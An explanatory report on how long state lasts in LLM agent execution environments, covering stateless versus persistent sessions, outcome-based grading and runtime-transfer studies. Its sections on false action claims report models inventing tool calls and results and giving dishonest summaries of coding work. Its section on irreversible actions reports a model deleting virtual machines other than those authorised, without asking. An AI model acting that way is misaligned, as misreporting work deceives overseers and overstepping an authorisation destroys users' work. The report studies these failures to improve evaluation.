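# Ephemeral and Persistent Execution Environments for LLM Agents, and How to Evaluate Agents in Each

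## What an execution environment is and what lasts between an agent's actions

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a program that connects an LLM to tools, so that some of this text has effects elsewhere, such as running a shell command on a machine, running Python code in an interpreter or sending a request to a booking system. The agent's execution environment is the machine, container or service where these actions take effect. A container is an isolated Linux system that software can create and destroy within seconds. Vendors often use "sandbox" for a container or virtual machine that serves one agent or one user. The harness is the software between the model and the environment. It parses the model's output, runs the action it contains, returns the result and enforces limits such as a timeout.

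Environments differ in how long the effects of an action last. In some, everything in memory is lost when a command finishes. Others keep a shell open for a whole task, and a few carry files and running programs from one task into the next. An agent plans each step on assumptions about what its earlier steps left in place, and those assumptions can be false in a short-lived environment. In a long-lived environment, whatever one test run leaves behind may affect the agent's score on the next.

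### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the basic cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies either with a final message or with a tool call, for example a request to run `ls` and report the output. If it is a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another call. One model call together with the action it leads to is a turn. (Bolin uses the word more broadly, for everything between a user's message and the agent's final reply, which may include hundreds of tool calls.)

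The model keeps nothing between calls. *Quine* (Ke, 2026) runs each agent as an ordinary Unix process and treats the model as a remote service, so the local program must supply all context in every request. Codex likewise resends the conversation history with each request. That history must fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) that one call can use for input and output combined. When the history grows past a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step that Bolin calls compaction. A detail can therefore drop out of the prompt while the file it concerns is still on disk.

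Anthropic's *Bash tool* documents a shell tool for developers who build on the company's Claude models. Claude returns the text of a command, and the developer's application runs it in its own shell and sends the output back with the next request. The requests don't carry the shell's state, so the application determines when the shell starts, how long it lasts and when to restart it. Whether an agent's variables survive therefore depends on the harness and the environment, and they may survive in one team's setup but not in another's, even with the same model.

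### Where state can live

After a few turns the effects of an agent's work lie in several places, each with a lifetime of its own.

| Place | What it holds | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Model's context | Instructions, earlier actions and the output they printed | When the harness compacts or cuts the history, or opens a new conversation |
| Process memory | Python variables, imported modules, open connections | When the process exits or restarts |
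| Environment variables | Settings such as a search path or an access key | With the process that holds them; child processes receive copies |
| Files | Code, data, installed packages, logs | When someone deletes them, or when the disk beneath them goes |
| Services | Database rows, queued jobs, user accounts | When someone deletes or restores them; a service outside the container outlives it |
| Outside world | Sent messages, payments, published software | Often never; a further action may compensate |

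Environment variables are the layer most likely to surprise a newcomer. Ke explains that a child process inherits an independent copy of its parent's variables, and changes to the copy do not reach the parent. If a harness launches a new shell for every command, a variable set with `export` is lost when that shell exits, and the next shell starts with the harness's original values. A change to the working directory is lost in the same way, since each process has its own.

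How long files and process memory last depends largely on the provider's defaults, which vary. According to Cloudflare's *Sandbox lifecycle*, a container stops after ten minutes of inactivity and loses all its files, processes and variables. In OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, a tool that lets a model run Python, the inactivity limit is 20 minutes, after which the data is unrecoverable. OpenAI also hosts longer-lived workspaces for agents, which it may delete after an hour without activity or keep-alive signals. Files in a designated outputs folder become fixed copies that users can still download after the workspace expires. E2B terminates a sandbox at its timeout unless the developer has chosen to pause it instead. Vercel saves the filesystem by default when a session stops and boots the next session from it.

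Daytona's container sandboxes keep their files when they stop and restart, but lose everything in memory. Its virtual machines can pause and later resume with their processes still running.

A sandbox's name is therefore weak evidence of its contents. Under Cloudflare's default, a request to the same name reaches the old files after nine minutes of inactivity, but an empty workspace after eleven.

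Destroying the container does not remove the state in the last two rows of the table, unless the service ran inside the container. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting state, counts credentials, lists of open commitments and a partly completed purchase among the things that can outlive a task. State can also remain in the harness. Developers generally assume that the frameworks they use to build harnesses, such as LangChain and CrewAI, clear tool registrations and event subscriptions when a session ends. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) argues that some of this state escapes the usual cleanup, and that a later event can reactivate it without any request from the user.

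### From turn to turn, and from trial to trial

A trial is one attempt by an agent at one task. State can persist between turns of the same trial, between trials, both, or neither.

The runtime contract determines what lasts across the first gap. *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts* (May, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study that trained agents under one contract and ran them under another, defines it for Python variables. Under a persistent contract, variables created on one turn still exist on the next, while a stateless contract starts every turn with a fresh namespace, so earlier variables are gone. An agent that stores inspected records in a variable called `items` can therefore use `items` again on the next turn only under a persistent contract. Under both contracts, the agent's changes to the task's own objects remain. Similarly, a stateless shell call normally loses process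 memory but keeps the files.

For the second gap, Ding and colleagues contrast episodic agents, which reset after each task, with always-on agents, whose behaviour depends on state from before the current task. An always-on agent does not have to run continuously. A coding assistant that runs once a week counts as always-on if it keeps a repository's conventions from the week before.

The word "stateless" regularly causes confusion because writers use it for different boundaries. Anthropic calls its API stateless, meaning that nothing about the shell passes from one request to the next. Ding and colleagues describe an episodic agent as stateless between tasks. A stateless runtime contract means that the runtime keeps no state between turns. An agent can be stateless between requests and between turns and still work in a directory that contains files from last month.

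Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often runs in just that situation, on a developer's own machine. It is a mixed case between turns. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, each shell command runs in a separate process and exported variables do not reach the next command. A change of directory does carry over as long as it stays inside the project or another directory that the user has added, and background commands such as development servers keep running. mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately small coding agent, launches every action as an independent process. Together with two persistent designs, these fill the four possible combinations:

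| | New environment for each trial | Environment carried into the next trial |
|---|---|---|
| **Stateless calls** | mini-SWE-agent in a container that exists for one task | Claude Code on a developer's machine (mostly stateless between commands) |
| **Persistent session** | An application that keeps one shell open for Anthropic's bash tool, in a container it destroys after the task | A Daytona virtual machine that pauses after one task and resumes, processes intact, for the next |

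A single product can support every combination in the table. In the 0.x versions of Cloudflare's sandbox software, if a developer names a sandbox after a user, they return to the same container for as long as it stays active. If they instead generate a random name and destroy the sandbox afterwards, they get a new container each time. The `enableDefaultSession` setting independently controls whether successive commands share a shell.

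### One action in three environments

Suppose an agent's first action consists of four shell commands:

```
cd /app
export MODE=test
echo "ready" > notes.txt
node server.js > server.log 2>&1 &
```

An agent's first action might change directory, set a variable, write a file and start a web server in the background. Which of these effects remain for the second action depends on where that action runs.

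| Effect of the first action | Stateless call, same container | Persistent session | Fresh container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working directory is `/app` | No | Yes | No |
| `MODE` is `test` | No | Yes | No |
| `/app/notes.txt` exists | Yes | Yes | No |
| Server is running | Usually | Yes | No |

Cloudflare's *Session management* demonstrates most of this with real calls. With the default session on, running `cd /app` and then `pwd` in a separate call prints `/app`. With it off, `pwd` prints `/workspace`, the directory in which every command starts. Files and running processes belong to the whole sandbox, so a server started in one session appears in another session's process list. Python variables can also persist between calls. In Cloudflare's *Code interpreter*, one call sets `radius = 5` and a later call in the same context uses it to compute the area of the circle.

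In the first column, the file exists, but a second action that uses `notes.txt` without its full path will look in the starting directory and return an error that there is no such file. An agent could easily conclude that the write had failed. The last row includes "usually" because some harnesses stop every process that a command has started as soon as the command ends, which stops the server along with its shell.

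Persistent sessions can also break partway through a task. A command that waits for input blocks the shell, and Anthropic advises developers to set a deadline and, when it passes, kill the shell and everything it started, then open a new one. After that, the directory, the variable and the server are gone and only the file remains, which leaves the agent worse off than under stateless calls. Anthropic also describes a session after an ordinary restart as free of running processes, but its sample code kills only the shell, so a background server could keep running and occupy its network port. Developers who adapt this code should check which processes are still running after a restart.

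Nothing from the earlier container remains in the fresh one, so the server is no longer running, but the model's context still describes it as running. The agent can discover this only by running a new command.

Product behaviour in this area changes quickly. According to Cloudflare's *Migrate from Sandbox SDK 0.x*, the 0.x versions will receive only bug and security fixes until 31 December 2026, and default sessions are among the features to avoid in new work. Preview documentation for version 1.0 removes sessions. Each command is independent, and the developer passes the directory and variables with every call. An evaluation that relied on the old default would need changes to keep the same runtime contract after an upgrade.

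### Tasks, trials and outcomes

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines several more terms useful for testing agents. A task specifies what the agent receives and what counts as success. One attempt at it is a trial, and evaluators usually run several because a model's output varies between attempts. A grader is the logic that scores some aspect of a trial, and one task can have several graders. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including messages, reasoning, tool calls and their results. The outcome is the state of the environment at the end of the trial. Anthropic also distinguishes the agent's harness from the evaluation harness, which is the infrastructure that runs the tasks, records the steps and adds up the grades.

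Anthropic illustrates the difference between transcript and outcome with an agent that books flights. The transcript may end with the agent saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A grader that reads only the final message would pass an agent that made this claim but booked nothing. Two established benchmarks therefore check the environment. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, looks in the site's backend to confirm that an order went through, since a confirmation page could appear without one. OSWorld, which gives agents a full desktop, inspects files, application settings and database contents after the task. Even a trial that ends normally needs such a check because, as OpenAI warns users of its hosted workspaces, a completed turn does not mean every tool succeeded.

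When an agent is judged by the outcome, its score depends on how long the environment lasts. If the container holding the flight database disappears before the grader runs its query, the grader has no outcome to judge. If the database survives from an earlier trial in which the agent booked the flight, the query finds the old reservation, and an agent that has done nothing can pass.

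## Choosing stateless calls or a persistent session, and how each keeps an agent in touch with the real state

A grader can query the database directly at the end of a trial, but during the trial the agent sees only the output of its own actions and must infer the rest. An agent is grounded to the extent that its assumptions about its environment are true. If it assumes that `notes.txt` is in the current directory and the file is somewhere else, it is poorly grounded on that point, even if its next command looks sensible. Stateless calls and persistent sessions tend to produce different mistaken assumptions.

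### True state, observation and belief

Researchers often describe this problem using the notation of the partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting without seeing everything. The true state at step *t*, *s<sub>t</sub>*, is everything in the environment, including files, variables, processes and database rows. The observation *o<sub>t</sub>* is what the agent receives after its last action. The belief *b<sub>t</sub>* is the agent's estimate of the true state, formed from its previous belief, its last action and the new observation. The agent chooses its next action based on *b<sub>t</sub>*, but the action takes effect on *s<sub>t</sub>*.

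An LLM agent's observation is the text that the harness returns, usually whatever the command printed. In most agents, the model infers a belief afresh on each call from the history in its prompt, rather than storing one. "Belief" is therefore shorthand for the assumptions behind the next action, such as "the table has 1,000 rows".

An agent doesn't see state changes that print nothing. In Python, `df = df.dropna()` removes every row with a missing value from a table without printing anything, so the agent can only guess the table's new size. Truncated output can also hide state. *Dude, Where's My State?* (Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) shows a coding agent that edited a file after a truncated view had omitted a line that the correct fix changes, and the next test failed.

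The same paper defines how much an agent must retain. It groups the histories that could have led to the present point, putting two in the same group if every possible continuation of the task requires the same output after either. With *N* groups, the agent needs at least log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits about the past. In the paper's example, an agent has explored a timezone bug and must now name the file to edit and the kind of date-time to return. Six explorations lead to four different answers, so two bits are enough and the agent can forget everything else. The bits can be in the prompt, a file or any other store the agent can read. The agent needs the same number of bits under either runtime contract, but the contract determines whether process memory can hold them.

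Mehrotra and colleagues also tested whether missing information causes errors or merely accompanies hard tasks. In a synthetic task, four models stored labelled values and later had to recall them, but the harness showed only the four most recent results out of eight they might need. When the required value was missing, accuracy averaged 11.3%. It rose to 100% when the harness restored that value and fell to 0% when it inserted an irrelevant value of the same length. Early errors also spread to later steps. One 64-step synthetic run of sums contained 19 errors at steps with a missing input and 26 more at steps where the model correctly added numbers that were already wrong. In 3,592 runs of a real coding agent, however, a higher peak demand for information had no significant association with failure once the researchers adjusted for run length and task difficulty.

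### Errors under stateless calls

When nothing stays in memory between actions, the agent can recover an earlier result by copying it from the transcript, recomputing it, or reading it from a file.

Having the model type values into the next script is the riskiest way to carry them over. Suppose one action prints 200 customer numbers and the model types them into the next script as a list. It has to reproduce every digit, and if the harness cut off the output after 150 numbers, the model may invent the other 50. The script still runs without an error, because the invented numbers are also valid Python values.

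Recomputing avoids copying, but each script reloads the data and queries the same services again. If the data changed in between, or if the script draws a random sample without fixing the seed, the agent compares results from two different tables. Agents also give up on reconstruction too early. Mehrotra and colleagues found that, of 88 trials where a model had to rebuild a missing result from earlier ones, 69 succeeded with the minimum number of reads and 19 stopped before reaching the target. Repetition also uses more tokens. May and colleagues measured 4.4 times the usage, along with repeated missing-variable errors, in an agent they had trained to rely on lasting variables.

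A missing variable in Python is fairly harmless because the interpreter prints a `NameError`, and the agent learns at once that its belief was false. But the shell by default replaces an unset variable with nothing and continues. If an agent runs `export BUILD_DIR=/app/build` in one stateless call and `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` in the next, the second command becomes `rm -rf /*` and starts deleting the whole filesystem. Putting `set -u` at the top of each command makes the shell stop with an error instead.

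### Errors in a persistent session

In a persistent session, values remain between calls, but the agent's beliefs about them can become wrong. A variable can go stale when its source changes. For example, Python loads a module once per process. If an agent fixes a function in `prices.py` and calls it again in the same session, the old version runs, and the agent may conclude that a correct fix has failed and undo it. A stateless call would have loaded the edited file.

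An agent can easily lose track of the working directory because commands rarely print it. An agent that ran `cd /app/tests` ten turns ago and now writes `config.json` creates the file in the tests folder. The write succeeds, the application keeps reading the old file in `/app`, and no error points to the cause.

Background processes cause a similar problem. A server that the agent started before an edit keeps serving the old code, so the agent's tests may check code it has already replaced. This can also happen under stateless calls if the harness leaves background processes running. The harness can also report a false status for a background process, which misleads the agent even if it reads the status correctly. *Bug*, a post on Google's AI developer forum, describes an agent that ran a background command, received the status "RUNNING" long after the command had finished, and kept polling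 until the user cancelled it.

In long sessions, compaction also replaces old turns with a summary, which may omit a variable's name, a running process or a temporary change to a configuration file. Allowing more room for the summary only partly solves this. In one of Mehrotra and colleagues' tasks, the memory could hold all 16 results that later steps might need, but keeping the most recently used results scored 0.410, against 0.934 for keeping exactly the right window. Restoring the discarded results closed the gap.

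### A timeout, and whether to retry

Applying a change twice is perhaps the most damaging error an agent can make in a persistent session, because the data can look normal afterwards. Suppose `rows` holds 1,000 rows loaded from `data.csv`, and the agent must remove the first 100, which are test entries.

```
rows = rows[100:]
build_report(rows)   # slow
print(len(rows))
```

The time limit expires during `build_report`. The harness interrupts the code but leaves the interpreter running. The first line has already taken effect, but the agent receives only a timeout message. It assumes the action failed, asks for a longer limit, and sends the same code again.

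| Moment | True state | Observation | What the agent believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first attempt | 1,000 rows | `1000` | 1,000 rows |
| After the timeout | 900 rows | Timeout message | Still 1,000 rows |
| After the retry | 800 rows | `800` | Should be 900 rows |

The retry has removed 100 genuine rows. An agent can catch this by comparing the printed number with the expected one. If the last line had printed only "done", the output would not have revealed the loss.

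Suppose instead that the agent works with self-contained scripts, and the first line is `rows = load("data.csv")[100:]`. Every attempt starts from the 1,000 rows in the file and leaves 900. The agent's belief after the timeout is no more accurate than before, but the mistake doesn't affect the result. This protection covers only memory, so if the script saved the shortened table over `data.csv` before the timeout, the retry would start from 900 rows and leave 800, just as in the persistent session. A persistent session also avoids cutting the table in memory twice if the harness kills the interpreter at the timeout, because `rows` no longer exists and the retry stops with a `NameError`.

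In other tasks the persistent session is the safer choice. Suppose the agent must send 500 invoices through an outside service, and its code adds each invoice number to a set called `sent` when the service confirms it. The timeout comes after 300. In a persistent session, `sent` still holds those 300 numbers, so a retry can skip them and send only the remaining 200. A stateless script starts with an empty set and sends all 500, so 300 invoices go out twice. Even in a persistent session, the service may have accepted one more invoice that the code had no time to record. The agent should check that invoice with the service, or give each request a unique key that lets the service reject repeats.

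The half-finished change to the table was held in memory, while the file kept a known starting point. The invoice changes had already taken effect outside the session, and the only record of them was in memory. A stateless script that wrote each invoice number to a file on confirmation would work as well as the persistent session, and its record would also survive a crash.

### Notebooks as a precedent

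People had trouble with hidden state in persistent interpreters long before LLM agents did. In a computational notebook such as Jupyter, code cells share one running interpreter. The user can run cells in any order, edit a cell after running it, or delete a cell whose variables remain in memory. The notebook can then show code that could not have produced the results beside it, and the user finds out only after restarting the interpreter.

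*A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (Pimentel, Murta and colleagues, 2019) collected about 1.4 million notebooks from GitHub and tried to rerun those with a clear execution order. About 24% of these ran without an error, and about 4% reproduced their saved results. Many of the failures came from missing packages and data files, so the figures give only an upper limit on the harm from hidden state.

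Agents have an advantage over notebook users because the harness records every action in the order it ran. An evaluator can replay that record in a fresh interpreter and compare the results. The replay is unreliable for interrupted actions, because their effects depend on exactly when the timeout occurred, and these actions are the most likely to have left a mismatch.

### The case for each design

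The *FAQ* for mini-SWE-agent, developed by a team from Princeton and Stanford, argues for running each action as its own process, based on the team's experience with persistent shells. It lists three problems with typing commands into an open shell. First, the harness has no clear sign that a command has finished. The team tried watching process identifiers and waiting for the prompt to return, and found every such method unreliable. Second, a bad command can kill the shell. Third, interrupting a command can disturb the shell so that later output is wrong. All three damage the agent's observations, since it may read half of one command's output, or leftover output from the previous command, as the result of its latest action. When each action is its own process, the harness can detect when the process has ended and which output belongs to it.

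The drawback is that directory changes and exported variables don't last from one command to the next. The developers consider this minor, because the agent can put `cd /path/to/project` at the start of every command, and some models, including Claude, do so without instructions. Independent actions also simplify the infrastructure. *Nano SWE Agent*, mini-SWE-agent's package page, explains that moving from a local machine to a container means replacing one function call with `docker exec`. It also reports a score above 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. This is good evidence that coding agents can do without a persistent shell, but weaker evidence for other kinds of work, because nearly everything of value in a code repository is already in files.

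*CaveAgent* (Ran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite case, for a persistent session. Its agent works in a persistent Python interpreter, and the paper describes each turn as running a cell in a virtual notebook. Large tables, database connections and partial results stay in variables, and the prompt contains only short references to them. Under a text-only interface, the agent would have to print a table to carry it forward, which uses many tokens and loses detail. With the table in memory, the next action can use it by name, at full precision. Outside software can also read and set the variables directly, so a checker can inspect the actual objects instead of relying on what the agent printed.

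CaveAgent outperformed the comparison method in 11 of 12 settings on two tool-use benchmarks, raising success on multi-turn retail tasks by up to 13.5%. It used 28.4% fewer tokens overall than the best baseline, and up to 51% fewer on data-heavy tasks. These gains do not all come from persistence, because CaveAgent also replaces structured tool calls, which can express one call at a time, with Python code that can loop and branch. Testing persistence alone would require keeping the action format fixed.

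The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because their authors have different tasks in mind.

| Feature of the task | Reasonable default | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Work lives in files, as in a code repository | Stateless calls | Use full paths and set variables in each command |
| Objects are large or slow to rebuild | Persistent session | Save checkpoints and print sizes after each change |
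| The agent must use an interactive program, such as a debugger | Persistent session | Plan for the session to hang or die |
| Actions have effects that nobody can undo | Either | Keep the record of completed actions outside process memory |

### When the agent sees the state and ignores it

Both designs rely on the agent using the actual state once the environment reports it. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, found that embodied agents, which carry out household or laboratory tasks in a simulated world, often fail to do this. In the paper's opening example, an agent sees a knife on a countertop and then reasons that it still needs to find one. The paper calls this lapse observational neglect and identifies it as a predominant failure mode in unsuccessful runs on ALFWorld, a text-based household benchmark.

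To find the cause, they collected 100 cases of neglect from two kinds of trained agent. They measured the agents' beliefs by adding a yes-or-no question at a given point in the history, such as whether the key is in the box, and comparing the model's scores for "yes" and "no" as the next word. They then subtracted the model's preference when given the question without any history, and set the sign so that a positive number means agreement with the true state.

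They took this measurement before an action, after the action but before its result, and after the result. Before the action, the value was close to zero, which indicates no firm belief. After the action, it became strongly negative, which means the agent had formed a confident but false expectation. Seeing the result raised the value only slightly, and it stayed negative, a pattern Wang and colleagues call belief inertia. When they added a correct description of the environment to the prompt, the belief turned positive and the success rate on these cases rose markedly, so the agents could do the tasks once they had the facts right. The researchers selected the 100 cases for neglect, so the experiment explains the failure but does not show how often it happens.

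Their remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update, makes the agent write down, before each action, what it expected the last action to produce, whether the observation agrees, and a revised description of the environment. This description replaces the long history in the prompt. Across three benchmarks, the method raised success rates by an average of 3.28 percentage points when the researchers only prompted DeepSeek V3.2, and by 10.37 points when they trained Qwen models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters to work this way. With prompting alone, success on unseen ALFWorld tasks rose from 47.6% to 49.8%, while a variant that simply reflected several times used more reasoning tokens and reached 46.3%. In a separate comparison on the 3-billion-parameter model, the grounding rate rose from 0.89 to 0.98 and average token use per task fell from 1,213 to 893.

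Prompting produced modest gains and was tested on only one large model. The formula for the estimate also takes the new observation as an input, so the agent forms its "expectation" after seeing the output. Having the agent write its estimate before the harness reveals the output would be a stricter test. Either way, the method depends on informative observations. After the timeout in the table example, it could prompt the agent to notice that it does not know whether the rows are gone, but the agent would have to run another command to find out.

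### Keeping a record across a long task

*FlowState* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of facts getting buried in a long history or left out of a summary. It keeps a structured set of notes about the task, which the paper calls "execution state", though this is unrelated to process memory. Each note records one of five things: the user's preferences, knowledge from tool outputs, attributes of particular things, the agent's judgements, or artifacts it has produced. Notes link to one another and to the raw tool output they are based on. The full notes stay outside the prompt, which contains only an index with a one-line summary of each. At each step the model can add or revise notes for the current request, open older ones by name, and follow their links.

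The paper illustrates this with a hotel booking. A user books hotel A for $200 and wants to reconsider if hotel B becomes cheaper. Much later, B's price drops to $160. An agent that has lost the cancellation terms would switch, but cancelling A costs $80, so switching would bring the total to $240. FlowState lets the agent open the old booking decision, follow its link to the cancellation terms and keep A.

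Li and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash with FlowState and compared it with the same model working from its full history. With FlowState, average success on MemoryArena, a benchmark of linked subtasks, was 4.55 percentage points higher, and token use was 43.2% lower. On τ³-Bench, which simulates customer service under business rules, the pass rate was 13.95 points higher with 40.6% fewer tokens.

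| Task | Full history | FlowState |
|---|---|---|
| Web shopping, success | 0.0% | 5.3% |
| Group travel, success | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Mathematics, success | 30.0% | 37.5% |
| Physics, success | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Airline service, pass rate | 58.0% | 78.0% |
| Retail service, pass rate | 73.7% | 81.6% |

Success on shopping and travel was very low, which the average doesn't show. FlowState's advantage there is clearer in partial progress (42.9% against 21.1% on shopping). In retail, more tasks passed, but the accuracy of individual actions fell by 4.9 points. Removing the step-by-step updating of notes reduced success on both shopping and travel to zero. Keeping every old note in the prompt instead used about two and a half times as many tokens on shopping and lowered the success rate.

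FlowState preserves what the agent once observed, but the environment may have changed since. If hotel A changes its cancellation terms, the note still matches its evidence, but both are out of date. The FlowState paper acknowledges that such a system could carry outdated assumptions into later decisions. It also cites STALE, a benchmark in which agents failed to recognise that an old memory was no longer valid even when the newer information was available. An agent that inherits files from an earlier task may accept flawed work in the same way.

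### Claims about actions that never happened

An agent can also report an action it never took. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code for users, although it had no tool to do so. That model is now several generations old, and more recent measurements show large improvements.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often models avoided inventing anything when a prompt called for a capability they lacked. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 35.1% of cases, Opus 4.6 in 26.0%, and Mythos Preview in 84.8%. The two Opus models often made up both a tool call and its result, as if a shell or database had responded. When Mythos Preview avoided this, it typically said that it had no such tool and offered an alternative. For the next release, Digital Applied's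 *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, down from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The problem persists. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), an analysis of the same June card, describes six recurring kinds of failure in 886 real sessions inside Anthropic. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, rates the model as less likely than its predecessors to invent inputs or falsely claim to have completed a task. It also finds the model less honest under pressure, for instance when a system prompt contains a request to assert something false that the model judges to be low in harm.

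OpenAI's published evidence is less specific. The GPT-5.4 Thinking system card describes recurring tests for deceptive behaviour, which serve mainly to catch regressions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour with GPT-6 Astra as with Sol, another of its models, but the count covers every kind of misaligned behaviour. The companies' rates cannot be compared because their prompts and definitions differ. An evaluator who needs a rate for a particular agent has to measure it in that agent's own harness, which is easy because the harness runs and lists every tool call.

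### Checks before and after an action

The simplest check is to print whatever the action was supposed to change. After a deletion the agent prints the row count, and after an edit it prints the changed lines. The agent can also write code that is safe to repeat. In the table example, this would have prevented the loss:

```
assert len(raw) == 1000
clean = raw[100:]
print(len(raw), len(clean))
```

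This code saves the result under a new name and leaves `raw` unchanged, so a second run gives 900 rows again. The first line stops the code if the table is not what the agent expects. If the original code had started with a similar check on `rows`, the retry would have raised an error before removing anything.

After a timeout, the agent should assume that the action may have taken effect in full, in part or not at all, and query the state before trying again. The harness can help by stating in the timeout message whether the interpreter survived. It can also add a short status line to every observation, listing the working directory, the running background processes and, in a persistent session, the names and sizes of the main variables. Wang and colleagues' experiment with a correct description of the environment suggests that agents benefit from such information. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez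 et al., 2024) is an older precedent, with a harness that blocked common mistakes and gave the model concise feedback on the effects of each command. The same team later dropped most of that interface from mini-SWE-agent because newer models no longer needed it. A status line is still useful to a stronger model because it supplies facts the model cannot otherwise know.

Re-reading the state matters most before an irreversible action. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a user who authorised deleting three numbered virtual machines. The model could not find those names where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking and killed their active processes. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one of them might be lost. A harness can require the agent to list its targets and compare them with the user's request, and can block the deletion if they differ.

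The harness can record a checksum each time the agent reads a file and reject an edit if the file has changed since. This also catches changes made by another process or a person. The state can still change between the check and the action. Where that matters, as with bookings or payments, the service itself has to make the check and the change in a single step.

At the end of a task in a persistent session, the agent or harness can rerun the final code in a fresh process, on a copy of the original inputs. This is like restarting a notebook and running every cell from the top. If the code depends on a variable that existed only in the old session, it raises an error, and if the agent applied a change twice in that session, the result is different.

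## Testing an agent under a runtime it was not trained for

If an agent learned to work in an interpreter that kept variables between turns, it can rely on that persistence out of habit. Developers often fine-tune agents (train an existing model further) on traces, which are transcripts of another model's successful runs. A trace shows both how to solve a task and where to keep intermediate results. In a persistent trace, the agent reuses variables from earlier turns, while in a stateless trace it prints or rebuilds what it needs.

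May and colleagues ask whether an agent trained under one runtime contract still solves its task under the other. They call this runtime transfer. Most benchmarks can't measure it because they run every agent in the same harness, where a low score could mean that the agent lacks skill or that it expects a different interface.

### Two kinds of training, two runtimes

The researchers started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. For each of three task families, they fine-tuned one agent on 1,000 persistent traces and another on 1,000 stateless traces. They paired each persistent trace with a stateless trace of the same task instance and the same tools, and kept the pair only if both traces passed the same quality checks. They then ran each agent under both runtimes, which gave four conditions, including two where the runtime differed from the one the agent was trained for.

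All three families require the agent to build a record from tool feedback and use it later. In Opaque Knapsack, the main task, the record is a table of inspected items. In Navigation it is a map of locks, traps and keys, and in Rule Diagnosis it is a set of probes and a hypothesis that the agent revises when it finds a counterexample. An agent can solve every task under either contract.

### Opaque Knapsack and the per-turn cap

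In a knapsack problem, the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity. In the opaque version, the agent at first sees only a list of item names and must inspect an item to learn its weight, value and class. Only some classes are allowed, and the agent has to find out which, for instance from the error it gets when it tries to take a forbidden item.

Each item *i* has weight *w<sub>i</sub>* and value *v<sub>i</sub>*. The agent chooses a set *S* of items that maximizes total value while keeping total weight within the capacity *C*. Every item in *S* must belong to an allowed class, and the agent must have inspected it. The agent may inspect at most *B* different items, and repeat inspections do not count toward this limit.

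The score, called normalized optimality, is the value of the agent's selection divided by the best possible value, which an exact solver computes. If the best selection is worth 500 and the agent's is worth 385, the score is 0.77.

One Python action can contain a loop, so without a limit an agent can inspect 60 items in a single turn. The per-turn cap is the maximum number of tool calls per action. When an action reaches the cap, the runtime stops it before the next call. The agent still sees anything the action has already printed, and the runtime contract determines whether the action's variables survive.

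The researchers tested caps of 80 and 25 calls per turn. They chose these values before the main evaluation so that a full inspection, which takes about 50 observations, would fit in one turn under the higher cap but not the lower one. Each trial could last 40 turns, so even the lower cap allowed up to 1,000 calls in total. The training traces for this task also came from a cap of 25, so an unfamiliar limit can't explain the results at that cap.

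### Results at caps of 80 and 25

The table gives mean normalized optimality on the same 25 instances, each with 40 to 65 items.

| Training traces | Runtime at deployment | Cap of 80 | Cap of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | Persistent (matched) | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Persistent | Stateless | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Stateless | Stateless (matched) | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Stateless | Persistent | 0.23 | 0.12 |

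At a cap of 80, the persistent-trained agent kept much of its quality when it moved to the stateless runtime. Its token use changed more, rising 4.4-fold to about 162,000 per trial, and its code raised a missing-variable error on 3.8 turns per trial. At a cap of 25, its score fell to 0.07 and its token use rose to 498,000.

Rebuilding uses many tokens partly because the harness resends the history on every turn. If each turn adds *k* tokens to the history, the model processes roughly *kT*²/2 tokens over *T* turns, so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the token usage.

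With a cap of 80, the stateless-trained agent scored 0.23 in the persistent runtime and 0.51 in the stateless one. This is surprising, because an agent that rebuilds its data on every turn can still do so in a persistent interpreter. In the stateless runtime, which agent does better depends on the cap. The stateless-trained agent leads 0.26 to 0.07 with a cap of 25, but the persistent-trained agent leads 0.61 to 0.51 with a cap of 80, even though it was not trained for that runtime. A developer who tested at only one of these caps could choose the wrong agent for the other.

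### The runtime gap, the interaction and the cap moderation

May and colleagues summarise the table with three quantities. Let *Q<sub>PS</sub>*(*c*) be the mean score of the persistent-trained agent in the stateless runtime at cap *c*. In the subscript for each condition, the first letter gives the training runtime and the second gives the test runtime.

- The runtime gap, *G*(*c*) = *Q<sub>PP</sub>* − *Q<sub>PS</sub>*, is the quality that the persistent-trained agent loses in the stateless runtime.
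- The interaction, *D*(*c*) = (*Q<sub>PP</sub>* − *Q<sub>PS</sub>*) − (*Q<sub>SP</sub>* − *Q<sub>SS</sub>*), measures how much more the persistent runtime benefits the persistent-trained agent than the stateless-trained one. If persistence helped both equally, *D* would be zero.
- The cap moderation, *T* = *D*(25) − *D*(80), measures how much the interaction grows when the cap tightens.

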